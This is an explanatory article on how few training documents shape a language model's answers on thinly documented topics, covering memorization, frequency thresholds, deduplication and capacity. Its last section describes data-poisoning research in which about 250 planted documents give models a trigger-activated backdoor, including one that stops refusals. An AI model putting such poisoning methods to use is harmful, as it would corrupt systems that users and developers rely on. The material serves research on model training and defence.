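# How a few documents can determine what a language model says on thinly documented topics

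## What does it mean for a few documents to set a model's answers?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its developers fit the network's billions of parameters to an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. That text includes many pages about the French Revolution by writers who disagree with one another, and losing any one of those pages would hardly matter. It may include only a few dozen pages, or three, about the procedural rules of a lower court, a language with few writers, or a moral question that almost nobody argues about in print. How far those few pages determine the model's answer depends on how they reach the model and on what kind of effect we mean.

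### How a document reaches an answer

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nothing in this procedure marks a sentence as true or widely believed. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data and code for every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and the one after that used 50 or 100 billion more to teach the model to handle long documents. For Claude Opus 5, a commercial model, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives only a lower bound of 10 trillion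 text tokens. A page of 1,000 tokens is about one six-billionth of Olmo 3's pretraining text. If a page that small visibly affects an answer, the most likely reason is that little else in the data covers its subject.

Post-training turns this predictor of text into an assistant. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers new to the technology, describes the usual order. Developers first train the model on instructions paired with good responses (supervised fine-tuning). People then rank alternative responses, a separate network called a reward model learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that score well. The influential documents at this stage are demonstrations, rankings and the developer's statements of what it wants. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes the goal as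 an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in "Claude's constitution", which the company wrote, so one document can by design strongly influence the model's answers.

Retrieval supplies documents to a model without training it. Software fetches pages, often through a web search, and adds them to the model's input along with the question. *ConflictScore* (2026), a study of how models handle contradictory evidence, includes one template for this input: a line introducing documents from the web, an instruction to watch for conflicts between them, the documents, the question and two possible answers. Retrieval doesn't change the model's parameters, so the pages don't affect the next conversation unless the software fetches them again. Developers also add text to the input themselves. Willison (2026) reproduced part of Claude Opus 5's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a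 conversation. It included a paragraph about a suspension of access to two other Anthropic models in June 2026. The suspension came after the model's training data ended, so that paragraph is the model's only source of information about it unless the model can search.

### Sparse domains and concentrated sources

A sparse domain is a topic, language or question on which the training data contain few independent documents. Checking whether documents are independent takes some care. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) describes two reports of the same Anaheim Ducks preseason hockey game, published on different websites with slightly different wording but whole sentences in common. Bobby Ryan's two goals that night are a niche fact, and the two pages that record them may well count as only one independent source. *Long-Tail Knowledge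 in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) sorts rare knowledge into linguistic, cultural, specialist and temporal kinds, with examples ranging from rare diseases to local statutes.

Source concentration is the share of a domain's training text that comes from a few authors, sites or institutions. It can be high even where there are many pages. Quartz's *How a Scots Wikipedia scandal highlighted AI's data problem* (2020) reported that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written most of the Scots edition of Wikipedia, tens of thousands of articles in English spelled to imitate a Scottish accent. Someone who only counted pages would have thought the edition was a respectable corpus for a small language.

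One thinly discussed ethical question is how much the suffering of farmed fish or insects should weigh against cheaper food. Fewer people write about it than about abortion or capital punishment, and campaigners have more reason to write about it than most people do. *Assert, don't describe* (2026), a study of how wording shifts models' reasoning about animal welfare, cites work by Brazilek and colleagues in which Wikipedia edits by animal-welfare advocates influenced models' predictions.

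Outsiders can count the documents in Olmo 3's training data, but they can't do this for most commercial models. Anthropic, for example, lists Basque and Breton among the lower-volume languages in its training data and names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source, but gives no totals by language or site.

### Four different effects

Suppose the training data contain one long report on the welfare of fish in salmon farms. After training, a model might recite the report's opening paragraph or answer a question with its mortality figure. It might also write "suffering" where the industry writes "stock losses", or steer a user away from farmed salmon when planning a menu, even though the request had nothing to do with ethics. Each of these behaviors needs its own test, and a positive result on one is weak evidence about the others.

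Reproducing a passage is the easiest effect to check. A tester gives the model the start of a training text and checks whether it continues the text word for word, which is called verbatim memorization. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collects variants of this definition, including a looser one that accepts near-copies and a stricter one that counts only strings found in at most *k* training examples. It also reports that memorization rises more than proportionally with duplication, and that models seldom memorize text with few copies. A model is therefore unlikely to recite a lone report on salmon, even if the report influences its answers in other ways.

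A model recalls a fact when it can give it in response to wordings that the source never used. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed a model through successive checkpoints and found that, across languages, the probability of correct recall rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the data. Going from one mention to ten therefore raises that probability about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, so each of the first few documents adds far more than each later one.

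A framing is a choice of what to stress, and it can change a reader's judgement without changing any facts. *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models matched variants of Chinese news headlines and found that the variants shifted ratings of misleadingness and severity in four separately developed model families. Because the headlines were in the prompt, the experiment shows that framing in the input can affect a model's judgements, but it does not show whether a few training documents can pass on a lasting framing.

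A value affects a model's answers across many topics. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to estimate a quantity and told them that a good cause would receive a donation if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and a bad cause if it fell on the other. Because the true quantity has nothing to do with the donation, any shift in the estimates when the researchers swap the two causes comes from the model's preferences. The study reports that such shifts do occur. By this standard, a model that repeats the salmon report's verdict whenever salmon comes up has adopted a stance on salmon. To say that it holds a value, we would want to see the same concern in its answers about other subjects, such as hens or a budget.

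### Counterfactual influence

All four effects raise the same causal question: would the model have answered differently without the document? Zhang and colleagues made this precise. Let *x* be a training document, *x′* some other text, and *M* a measure of how well a model does on *x′*. The counterfactual influence of *x* on *x′* is then

infl(*x* ⇒ *x′*) = average *M* on *x′* with *x* in the training data − average *M* on *x′* with *x* left out.

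The averages are taken over many training runs on random subsets of the data, because two single runs differ too much by chance. For each of three text collections, the researchers trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so roughly 100 models saw any given document and 300 did not. Their *M* was the share of tokens that a model predicted correctly. Single training documents had almost no influence on a typical test text, but a few test texts were strongly influenced by one or two documents. A news story about a book by the retired Pope Benedict XVI raised accuracy on a near-identical story from another site by 12 percentage points, and one report of the Ducks game raised accuracy on the other by about 7 points. These models went through their data 60 times, far more often than a large modern model does, which inflates memorization. They were also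 small enough that strong influence came mostly from documents that shared wording with the test text.

Measuring each document's influence separately can miss their combined effect. If ten pages make the same claim, deleting one changes little, so each scores near zero even though together they may decide the answer. A few documents set a model's answer, then, if removing some small set of *k* documents before training changes which answer the model prefers. This definition requires a question with distinct answers and a record of the model's preference among them.

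Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, searched for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would change a simple text classifier's answer. One classifier wrongly labelled a favourable film review as negative. Removing a single training example, a hostile review of another film that also mentioned sex and drugs, would have reversed that answer. For many other texts, the set contained tens of examples, and for some the search found no set. They tested only linear models, for which estimates of influence are reliable. No one can retrain a frontier model thousands of times to run the same search exactly, so researchers rely on such estimates for large models.

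### A counting model

A few documents shift a model's answer more when there is little other text on the topic. Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, and a model favours each in proportion to the documents supporting it. Related topics supply a prior, or starting estimate, equivalent to 10 documents split evenly between A and B. The topic itself has 4 documents, also split evenly, so A's share is 7 out of 14, or 50%. If someone publishes 6 more documents, all supporting A, its share rises to 5 + 2 + 6 = 13 out of 20, or 65%. If the topic had started with 10,000 evenly split documents, the same six would raise A's share to only 5 + 5,000 + 6 = 5,011 out of 10,016, or about 50.03%.

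| Documents already on the topic | Share for A after six more |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11/16 = 68.8% |
| 4 | 13/20 = 65% |
| 100 | 61/116 = 52.6% |
| 1,000 | 511/1,016 = 50.3% |
| 10,000 | 5,011/10,016 = 50.03% |

In general, if the prior and the topic together amount to *N* documents, split evenly between two sides, adding *m* documents to one side raises its share by *m* / (2(*N* + *m*)). To reach 65% in the largest topic, a publisher would need 4,290 documents instead of six. The result also depends on the size of the prior, and ten documents is an arbitrary figure. With a prior worth 100 documents, the six would move the four-document topic only to 58 out of 110, or 52.7%. A few pages can therefore have little effect even on a thinly documented topic if the model carries over enough from neighbouring topics.

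In the removal test, A starts six documents ahead in every row of the table because of the six additions. Removing six of A's documents restores the tie and removing a seventh puts B ahead, so *k* is seven whether the topic began with 4 documents or 10,000. A small *k* occurs whenever opinion is almost evenly divided. The sign of a sparse domain is a small *k* together with a clear preference. Overturning a 65% answer takes seven removals in the small topic and would take 4,291 in the large one. Yang and colleagues found this combination in their classifiers, where some confident predictions depended on a small set of examples.

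Someone who can change which answer a document supports needs even fewer documents. Switching four documents from A to B gives B the lead, because each switch takes one document from A and adds one to B. *Datamodels* (2022) found the same asymmetry in image classifiers, whose predictions were easier to flip by mislabelling training examples than by removing them. Mislabelling 35 training examples, chosen separately for each image, was enough to flip the prediction for half of the test images in a standard collection.

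### Where the counting model fails

When a topic has one document on each side, counting documents predicts a model's answers fairly well. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained four models on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had a second biography that contradicted the first on their university or employer. When prompted for the disputed item, GPT-2 XL gave the two versions average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and the other three models split just as evenly. Models trained on only one version gave it 0.60 to 0.66. When the documents are evenly split, rewording the question can change which version a model favors, as an extra document would. Across five rewordings of the prompt, each version was the more probable one at least once for about half the people in GPT-2 XL and about two thirds in the other models.

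Those models trained on their biographies 20 or 40 times. In ordinary pretraining, a rare document is repeated far less, and networks have limited capacity. Badhe and colleagues describe how rare facts produce only occasional updates, which later training tends to overwrite. They also describe how networks represent more features than their internal space has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another, and infrequent ones are affected most. A document may therefore have less influence than a simple count would suggest, or none until the model has trained on its content several times. Xiong and colleagues report that models also tend to forget examples from early in training unless those examples are repeated. *Formality is Favored* (2024) found, again with invented biographies, that models prefer the version in formal prose when sources conflict, so six encyclopedia-style pages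 may outweigh six forum posts.

Counting documents also treats them as separate votes, whereas a network learns patterns that run through many of them. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. If the models only counted, the correct solution would get 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, it got 59% in a model of 86 million parameters, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution stayed just under 50% at every size. (A different false rule, which spoiled only the first multiplication, did become less probable than the correct solution, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.) These are toy models doing arithmetic, and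 opinions can't be marked right or wrong in the same way. But the result suggests that on thinly documented topics, a few documents that are wrong in the same systematic way can keep their full influence, while what the model has learnt elsewhere may partly offset scattered mistakes.

Post-training then changes the balance left by pretraining. A model that leans 65% towards A may decline to choose because, as Badhe and colleagues note, training on human feedback encourages hedging and abstention on obscure questions. A neutral reply is therefore weak evidence that the few documents had no effect. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces value biases in reward models, the networks that score answers during post-training, back to the pretrained models that developers build them from. Post-training can thus reintroduce a slant that came from thin pretraining text.

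## How often must something appear in training before a model learns it?

In experiments that measure what models retain, a language model may learn nothing from a document that appears less often than some threshold, which depends on the model's size and the rest of the training data. The counting model has no such threshold, because it gives every document some weight, however few there are.

### Counting the documents behind a fact

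Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents that bear on each question. They counted a document if it mentioned both the main entity in the question and the main entity in the answer. For a question about the city where the poet Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To find these documents, they searched 2.1 terabytes of training text with software that matches names to database entries. The counts are rough. When they checked one document for each of 300 questions by hand, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. A count of ten may therefore include only three or four documents that state the fact.

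BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the questions that had around ten relevant training documents and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. People given the background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so the models' lower accuracy on those questions was not simply because they were harder.

To test causation, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model of 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They then sampled 100 questions from each band of document counts and deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the collection. When they trained the model again, accuracy fell a long way on questions that had had many relevant documents but hardly changed on questions that had had few, most of which the first model had also got wrong. By this test, the few documents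 on an obscure fact had almost no influence on the answer because the model had never learnt the fact from them.

Accuracy on rare facts improved slowly with model size. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, it rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, and extending that line suggests that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy (the paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 10^15). The line comes from models trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, far fewer than Olmo 3, so it is a poor guide to current models. Kandpal and colleagues saw more promise in retrieval and expected little from gathering more web text. Across five separately built collections, the rank correlations between the numbers of relevant documents per question were 0.87 to 0.97, so a topic with few relevant documents in one collection usually has few in the others.

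### Copies and word-for-word recall

Much of what looks like wide coverage on the web is copying. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, searched four English collections for exact repeats of at least 50 tokens and for near-copies, documents that were nearly identical overall. One garbled 61-word sentence about wedding decorations appeared 61,036 times in C4. Near-copies made up less than 0.4% of the documents in Wikipedia, 3% in C4 and almost 14% in RealNews, a collection of news pages in which the same article often appears on several sites. Most groups of near-copies in C4 were pairs, but 280 groups had more than 5,000 members and the largest had 250,933. Many of the near-copies were machine-written pages, such as flight advertisements that differed only in the names of the cities.

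When Lee and colleagues trained models on text containing duplicates, more than 1% of the tokens the models produced without a prompt belonged to passages copied word for word from the training data. After they removed the duplicates and trained again, the models copied about a tenth as often and predicted new text just as well.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured how often models recite a passage depending on the number of copies in their training data. It mainly tested the GPT-Neo models, which have between 125 million and 6 billion parameters and were trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text. The researchers grouped passages by how many times they appeared in the Pile, up to about 900, drew 1,000 from each group, and checked whether the models reproduced the last 50 tokens of each passage exactly.

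The share of passages that the models reproduced rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies, and a model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the sample. To check that the models were recalling the passages and not guessing well, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of the sample after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. Failure to recite something from a short prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost it. The researchers deliberately filled the sample with duplicated text, so these percentages are much higher than the rate for ordinary web pages.

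### Why rare cases call for memorization

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that a learner may need memorization, which deduplication is meant to reduce, to do well on rare cases. His argument is about classifiers, which assign labels to examples. By his definition, a classifier has memorized an example's label if it would have been much less likely to predict that label had the example been left out of its training data.

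Many real datasets have a long tail, meaning that a large share of their examples belong to kinds that appear only once or twice. New cases come from the same tail. *SoK* (2023), an overview of research on memorization, explains that during training the only example of a rare kind looks statistically the same as a mislabelled example of a common kind. A learner therefore has to fit both or neither.

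Suppose a training set contains 1,000 rare kinds of item, with one example of each. There are two possible labels, and 100 of the examples have the wrong one. A learner that fits every example will later label 900 of the kinds correctly. One that dismisses isolated examples as noise has to guess, so it will get about 500 right. Fitting every example is the better policy until half the labels are wrong, but the learner also picks up the 100 errors because it can't distinguish them from the correct labels. In the same way, a model can learn as readily from one mistaken page on a thinly documented topic as from one correct page.

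*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first test of the theory on language tasks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites work on both images and language as support, but adds that memorization can do harm when many labels are wrong and that the theory's assumptions may not fit typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to say that memorizing rare cases can also help a model handle new combinations of them.

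Feldman's argument shows what a learner gains by memorizing rare cases. It doesn't show that a language model will have room for them all.

### Planting texts in known numbers

In studies of existing models, the effect of copying is hard to separate from the effects of other features of the text, since a much-copied sentence may also be a simple one. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by adding texts to the training data and choosing at random how often each appeared. The texts included book passages, Wikipedia passages, invented biographies, chats and test questions. Each appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for the smaller sets of texts. The researchers first deleted 7,540 web documents that matched the planted texts, so that the counts would be accurate. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500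 billion tokens of filtered web pages, with and without the planted texts, for eight models in total. The planted copies made up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one.

A single copy had a measurable effect in some tests. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, seeing a trivia question and its answer once raised accuracy on that question. After four copies of a sentence, models began to favour it over a paraphrase. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage made the 8-billion-parameter model assign it a higher probability, but the model showed signs of reciting it word for word only after 16. After 16 copies of a biography, the same model supplied a missing personal detail with close to 100% accuracy if the prompt contained the rest of the biography, but did much worse if the prompt gave only the name. Chats were the hardest case. The model had to identify which of ten usernames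 belonged to a described person, and after 64 copies it was right 34% of the time.

A more sensitive measure tests whether a text affected the model at all. It is the probability that a planted text is more predictable to the model than a comparable text the researchers withheld from training. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The models trained on 500 billion tokens scored as follows.

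| Copies | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The standard 8-billion-parameter model, which was not trained on the planted texts, scored between 0.49 and 0.55 on the same comparisons. A single copy in 500 billion tokens therefore had little or no effect that this method could detect. The larger model scored about as high with 16 copies as the smaller one did with 64, so an eightfold increase in size had roughly the same effect as a fourfold increase in copies.

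On nearly every task, recall rose more slowly with the number of copies when the model had trained on 500 billion tokens than when it had trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues conclude that a text's effect depends on its frequency relative to the whole training set, and they recommend dilution as a way to protect private information. Dilution also makes a thinly documented topic harder to learn. If relative frequency were all that mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would have the same effect as about 940 in the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3.

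Retention also depends on when a text appears in training. In six further runs with the 1-billion-parameter model, the researchers planted texts during only part of the training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not retained them. In its intermediate versions, recall rose while the copies arrived, peaked after the last one and then decayed, even for texts with 256 copies. When the copies came in the last quarter, the model retained more than when they were spread across the whole run. A developer that saves a chosen collection for the end of training, as the makers of Olmo 3 did with mathematics and code, may therefore give each document in it far more influence than its share of the tokens suggests.

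### A threshold below which nothing is learnt

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found a case in which learning does not increase gradually with how often a fact appears. They generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They reordered and reworded a biography's five sentences each time it appeared in training, so a model could not succeed by reciting one fixed string. The researchers mixed the biographies into a large collection of educational web pages and varied the mixing ratio, the fraction of all training tokens that came from the biographies. Then they prompted the model with the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and checked for the exact answer.

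Gu and colleagues trained a model with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies in the mixture. When biographies made up 10% to 25% of the mixture, the model's accuracy stayed near zero, and it began to improve steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies scored near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% accuracy at a share of 40%. Accuracy also jumped, from almost zero to more than 60%, when they varied the model's size and kept the share fixed. They repeated the experiment on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and found similar thresholds. They also found a threshold for a simple skill, calculating the slope of a line through two points.

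Longer training did not help models below the threshold. The researchers extended training at a ratio of 20% until the smaller model had processed each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times, but accuracy stayed near zero in both. Runs at other ratios showed why. As the ratio fell towards the threshold, the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew exponentially or faster.

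### Why limited capacity produces a threshold

Gu and colleagues attribute the jump to competition for storage capacity. A model of fixed size can store a limited amount of information, about two bits per parameter in earlier experiments they cite. Training reduces the average prediction error over all the text, so an ideal model would use each bit where it reduces that error most.

Suppose a fact comes up with frequency *f* per token of training text and takes *H* bits to specify. A birth year that could equally well be any of 64 years takes 6 bits. A model that has not stored the fact loses *H* bits of accuracy each time the fact comes up, and a model that has stored it loses none. Storing the fact thus lowers the average error by *fH* and uses up *H* bits of capacity:

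saving per bit spent on the fact = *fH* / *H* = *f*.

The length of the fact cancels out. A long fact has the same threshold as a short one.

The same bit could go towards predicting web text. Error on web text falls with capacity *M* roughly as a power law, *C* + *A*·*M*^(−*α*), where *C* is the error that no amount of capacity would remove and *A* and *α* are constants. The slope of that curve gives the value of one more bit:

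saving per bit spent on web text = *αA* / *M*^(*α*+1).

The ideal model stores the fact only if the first quantity is larger than the second. (This assumes that the facts are a small part of the mixture. If they are a large part, the second quantity shrinks in proportion to the web text's share.) The threshold frequency is therefore

*f*_threshold ≈ *αA* / *M*^(*α*+1),

which falls as a power of model size. The length of training appears nowhere in the formula. Going through the same mixture more often gives the model more exposures to the fact but leaves *f* as it was, and this accounts for the 3,000 fruitless exposures. The argument also implies that a model trained on nothing but facts of equal frequency has no threshold, since nothing competes with them. That may be why the invented biographies of Pham and colleagues took hold after 20 or 40 passes.

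A model with a capacity of a billion bits has about 500 million parameters. Gu and colleagues measured *α* as 0.283 on their web text. If more capacity could still remove one bit of error per token, so that *A*·*M*^(−*α*) = 1, the model's threshold is 0.283 divided by a billion, or one appearance in every 3.5 billion tokens. That is about 1,670 appearances in a training set of 5.9 trillion tokens. For a model ten times larger, the threshold is lower by a factor of 10^1.283, or 19, which leaves about 87 appearances. The larger model would therefore store a fact with 500 mentions completely, while the smaller one would store none of it. The one-bit assumption affects the absolute counts but not the factor of 19.

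The researchers tested the prediction by varying how often different groups of biographies appeared within one mixture and finding the lowest frequency at which each model still reached 80% accuracy. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152, fairly close to the predicted 1.283. The measured exponent implies that a model ten times larger has a threshold about 14 times lower. They also tested public models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency. The popularity threshold generally fell as model size increased, though at a different rate in each family.

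The two sets of experiments can be roughly compared. The 70-million-parameter model's threshold, at a ratio of about 30%, is about one appearance of each biography per 100 million tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters is about 114 times larger, so the measured exponent implies a threshold about 230 times lower, which is one appearance per 23 billion tokens, or about four copies in 100 billion. Wei and colleagues' model of that size could fill in nearly every detail after 16 copies, so the estimate is at least the right order of magnitude. However, they gave their model more help in the prompts, and the calculation extends the trend a little beyond the largest model that Gu and colleagues trained.

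The theory describes the best possible model of a given size after unlimited training. It leaves out forgetting and the order of the data, and it is hard to reconcile with the faint traces that Wei and colleagues detected well before their models could recall anything. The jump is sharp partly because the biographies were all equally frequent and equally hard to learn, so they crossed the threshold together. Real facts vary in frequency and difficulty, as Gu and colleagues point out, and a mixed collection may show no jump even if each fact has a threshold. This would make their result consistent with the gradual curves in studies of trivia. If thresholds are spread evenly along a logarithmic scale, the share of facts a model knows will rise smoothly with the logarithm of their frequency.

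Making a model ten times larger lowers the frequency needed for learning by a factor of about 14, but making the training set ten times larger makes each existing document ten times rarer. When both grow tenfold, the number of documents needed falls only by a factor of about 1.4. Experiments have also found a nearly constant number for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to change a model's behaviour.

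### When a translation counts as a copy

All of this depends on what counts as a repeat. Software that removes duplicates compares wording, so a French translation of an English report passes as a new document. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) found in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that a text and its translation are closer to being duplicates for more capable models. They took 1,000 web documents and altered each one by dropping words, swapping characters, changing capitals or translating the text into Chinese, French or German. For each altered version, they computed the gradient, the direction in which training on that text would push the model's parameters, and compared it with the original's gradient.

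In weaker models, the gradients from several kinds of altered version were no closer to the original's gradient than the gradient from an unrelated English page was. Surface features such as the language and capital letters dominated the gradient. In stronger models, the original and its altered versions consistently had more similar gradients, and larger models reached this stage after fewer training steps.

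Kazdan and colleagues describe the overlap with a number *ρ* between 0 and 1, the share of a document's distinctive push that comes from its meaning and not its wording. In their simplified theory, *n* versions of a single text provide as much independent information as

*n* / (1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1))

unrelated documents. With ten versions and *ρ* = 0.1, as in a weak model, this comes to 5.3. With *ρ* = 0.9 it comes to 1.1. To the stronger model the ten versions amount to hardly more than one source, and their common content gets close to ten repetitions. A claim that circulates in several languages may therefore pass the threshold in a large model although no single version would have done so. That last step is an inference. Kazdan and colleagues could not afford to train models large enough to recognise translations, so their training runs used exact repeats.

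Wei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on rewordings of each biography instead of exact copies. When the prompt contained everything except one detail, the model chose the right detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% for a model trained on exact copies. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the model trained on rewordings did better, at least for biographies with many versions. Varied wording seems to produce knowledge that a model can use in new contexts. But training on reworded exam questions left the model at chance on the originals.

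Fewer exact repeats are also needed to affect larger models. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) devoted 10% of the training tokens to a repeated set of documents. They varied the size of the set, repeating each document more often when the set was smaller. Prediction of new text suffered most at an intermediate number of repeats, about 1,400 for a model with 34 million parameters and about 155 for one with 344 million. At about 155 repeats, the larger model did only as well as a model trained without repeats using 67% of the computation. The researchers did not measure recall, but they attribute the damage to a trade-off between memorizing the repeated documents and learning general patterns. If they are right, this trade-off begins after far fewer repeats in larger models.

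### What a thinly documented topic leaves behind

If a model learns a claim only after it appears a certain number of times, repetition can matter more than the number of independent sources in a sparse domain. Suppose 40 researchers each publish one report on the welfare of farmed salmon, each with a different finding, and 400 news sites copy a trade association's statement on the same subject. With the threshold of 87 appearances from the numerical case, a model would learn the statement and none of the findings. Its answers would come from the trade association even though 40 of the 41 independent sources are researchers.

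Gu and colleagues produced a version of this effect on purpose. Their 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing from the full set of 1.28 million biographies. When they kept only a quarter of the biographies at the same mixing ratio, so that each one appeared more often, accuracy rose to 24%. Accuracy was 37% when they kept half, but near zero when they kept 62.5%. In another experiment, they added summaries to Wikipedia biographies, listing only name, birth date and occupation. Summaries that came to 30% of the original text's length increased the number of facts learned twentyfold. On a thinly documented topic, a model may learn more from a narrow set of frequently repeated statements than from a more varied literature of the same size. Short, formulaic statements have an advantage because they can be repeated more often in the same number of tokens.

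Deduplication can therefore help or harm. Reducing the trade association's statement to a single copy removes its advantage over the 40 reports but doesn't lift any of them over the threshold, so the model may learn nothing specific about salmon welfare. If the news sites had reworded or translated the statement, many versions would probably survive deduplication.

A model can answer questions about a topic even if it has learnt nothing about it. Wei and colleagues' standard models had never seen the invented biographies, yet they guessed people's nationalities from their names with some success, because names and nationalities are correlated in ordinary text. A plausible or even correct answer on an obscure subject therefore may not come from the few documents that discuss it.

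## Why can the same few hundred documents change a small model and a large one?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that about the same number of documents was enough to give every model they trained a backdoor, which is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. If a document's effect depended only on its share of the training text, a model trained on twenty times as much data would have needed twenty times as many documents.

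### 250 documents at every model size

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They gave each model about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a computing budget, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

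The backdoor was a simple one, meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. The rise was above 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the backdoor failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

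The runs with half and double the data are the most informative, because the amount of text changes while the model stays the same size.

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Frequency | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 6 billion | 100 | 1 per 60 million tokens | failed |
| 600 million | 24 billion | 250 | 1 per 96 million tokens | worked |
| 2 billion | 20 billion | 100 | 1 per 200 million tokens | failed |
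| 2 billion | 80 billion | 250 | 1 per 320 million tokens | worked |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 250 | 1 per 1,040 million tokens | worked |

At both of the smaller model sizes, the backdoor failed when the poisoned documents made up a larger share of the training data, and worked when there were more of them but they made up a smaller share. Its success therefore can't depend only on whether that share passes some threshold.

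The three document counts are too far apart to show exactly how constant the required number is. It lies between 100 and 250 for each model, so it could vary between models by a factor of up to 2.5 without the results showing it. But if the required number were a fixed share of the data, the 13-billion-parameter model would have needed about 22 times as many documents as the smallest one.

### The same result in partly trained and finished models

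Souly and colleagues then kept the model the same and varied its training data. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose intermediate versions were public, and taught it to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed, whether those examples made up 0.1% or 5% of the new data. Another test started from versions of Pythia that were a quarter, half and almost all of the way through training. With the size of the updates held equal, each version learned the backdoor after about four batches of poisoned examples. (A batch is the group of examples that a model processes before each update of its parameters.) The amount of ordinary text the model had already trained on made no visible difference.

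The pattern also held in fine-tuning, where developers train a finished model further on a smaller dataset. The researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older commercial model, to switch languages, using 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. In all three cases, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for the success rate to pass 80%. A curve they fitted to these results implies that a hundred times more data raises the number needed by only about a sixth, although they caution that other curves would fit about as well. The number needed also depended only weakly on the amount of clean data when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, to stop refusing requests after a trigger.

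The required number depends on how the model is trained. When the researchers raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, the number of examples GPT-3.5 Turbo needed fell from 90 to 20. A developer with different training settings could therefore need more or fewer than 250 documents.

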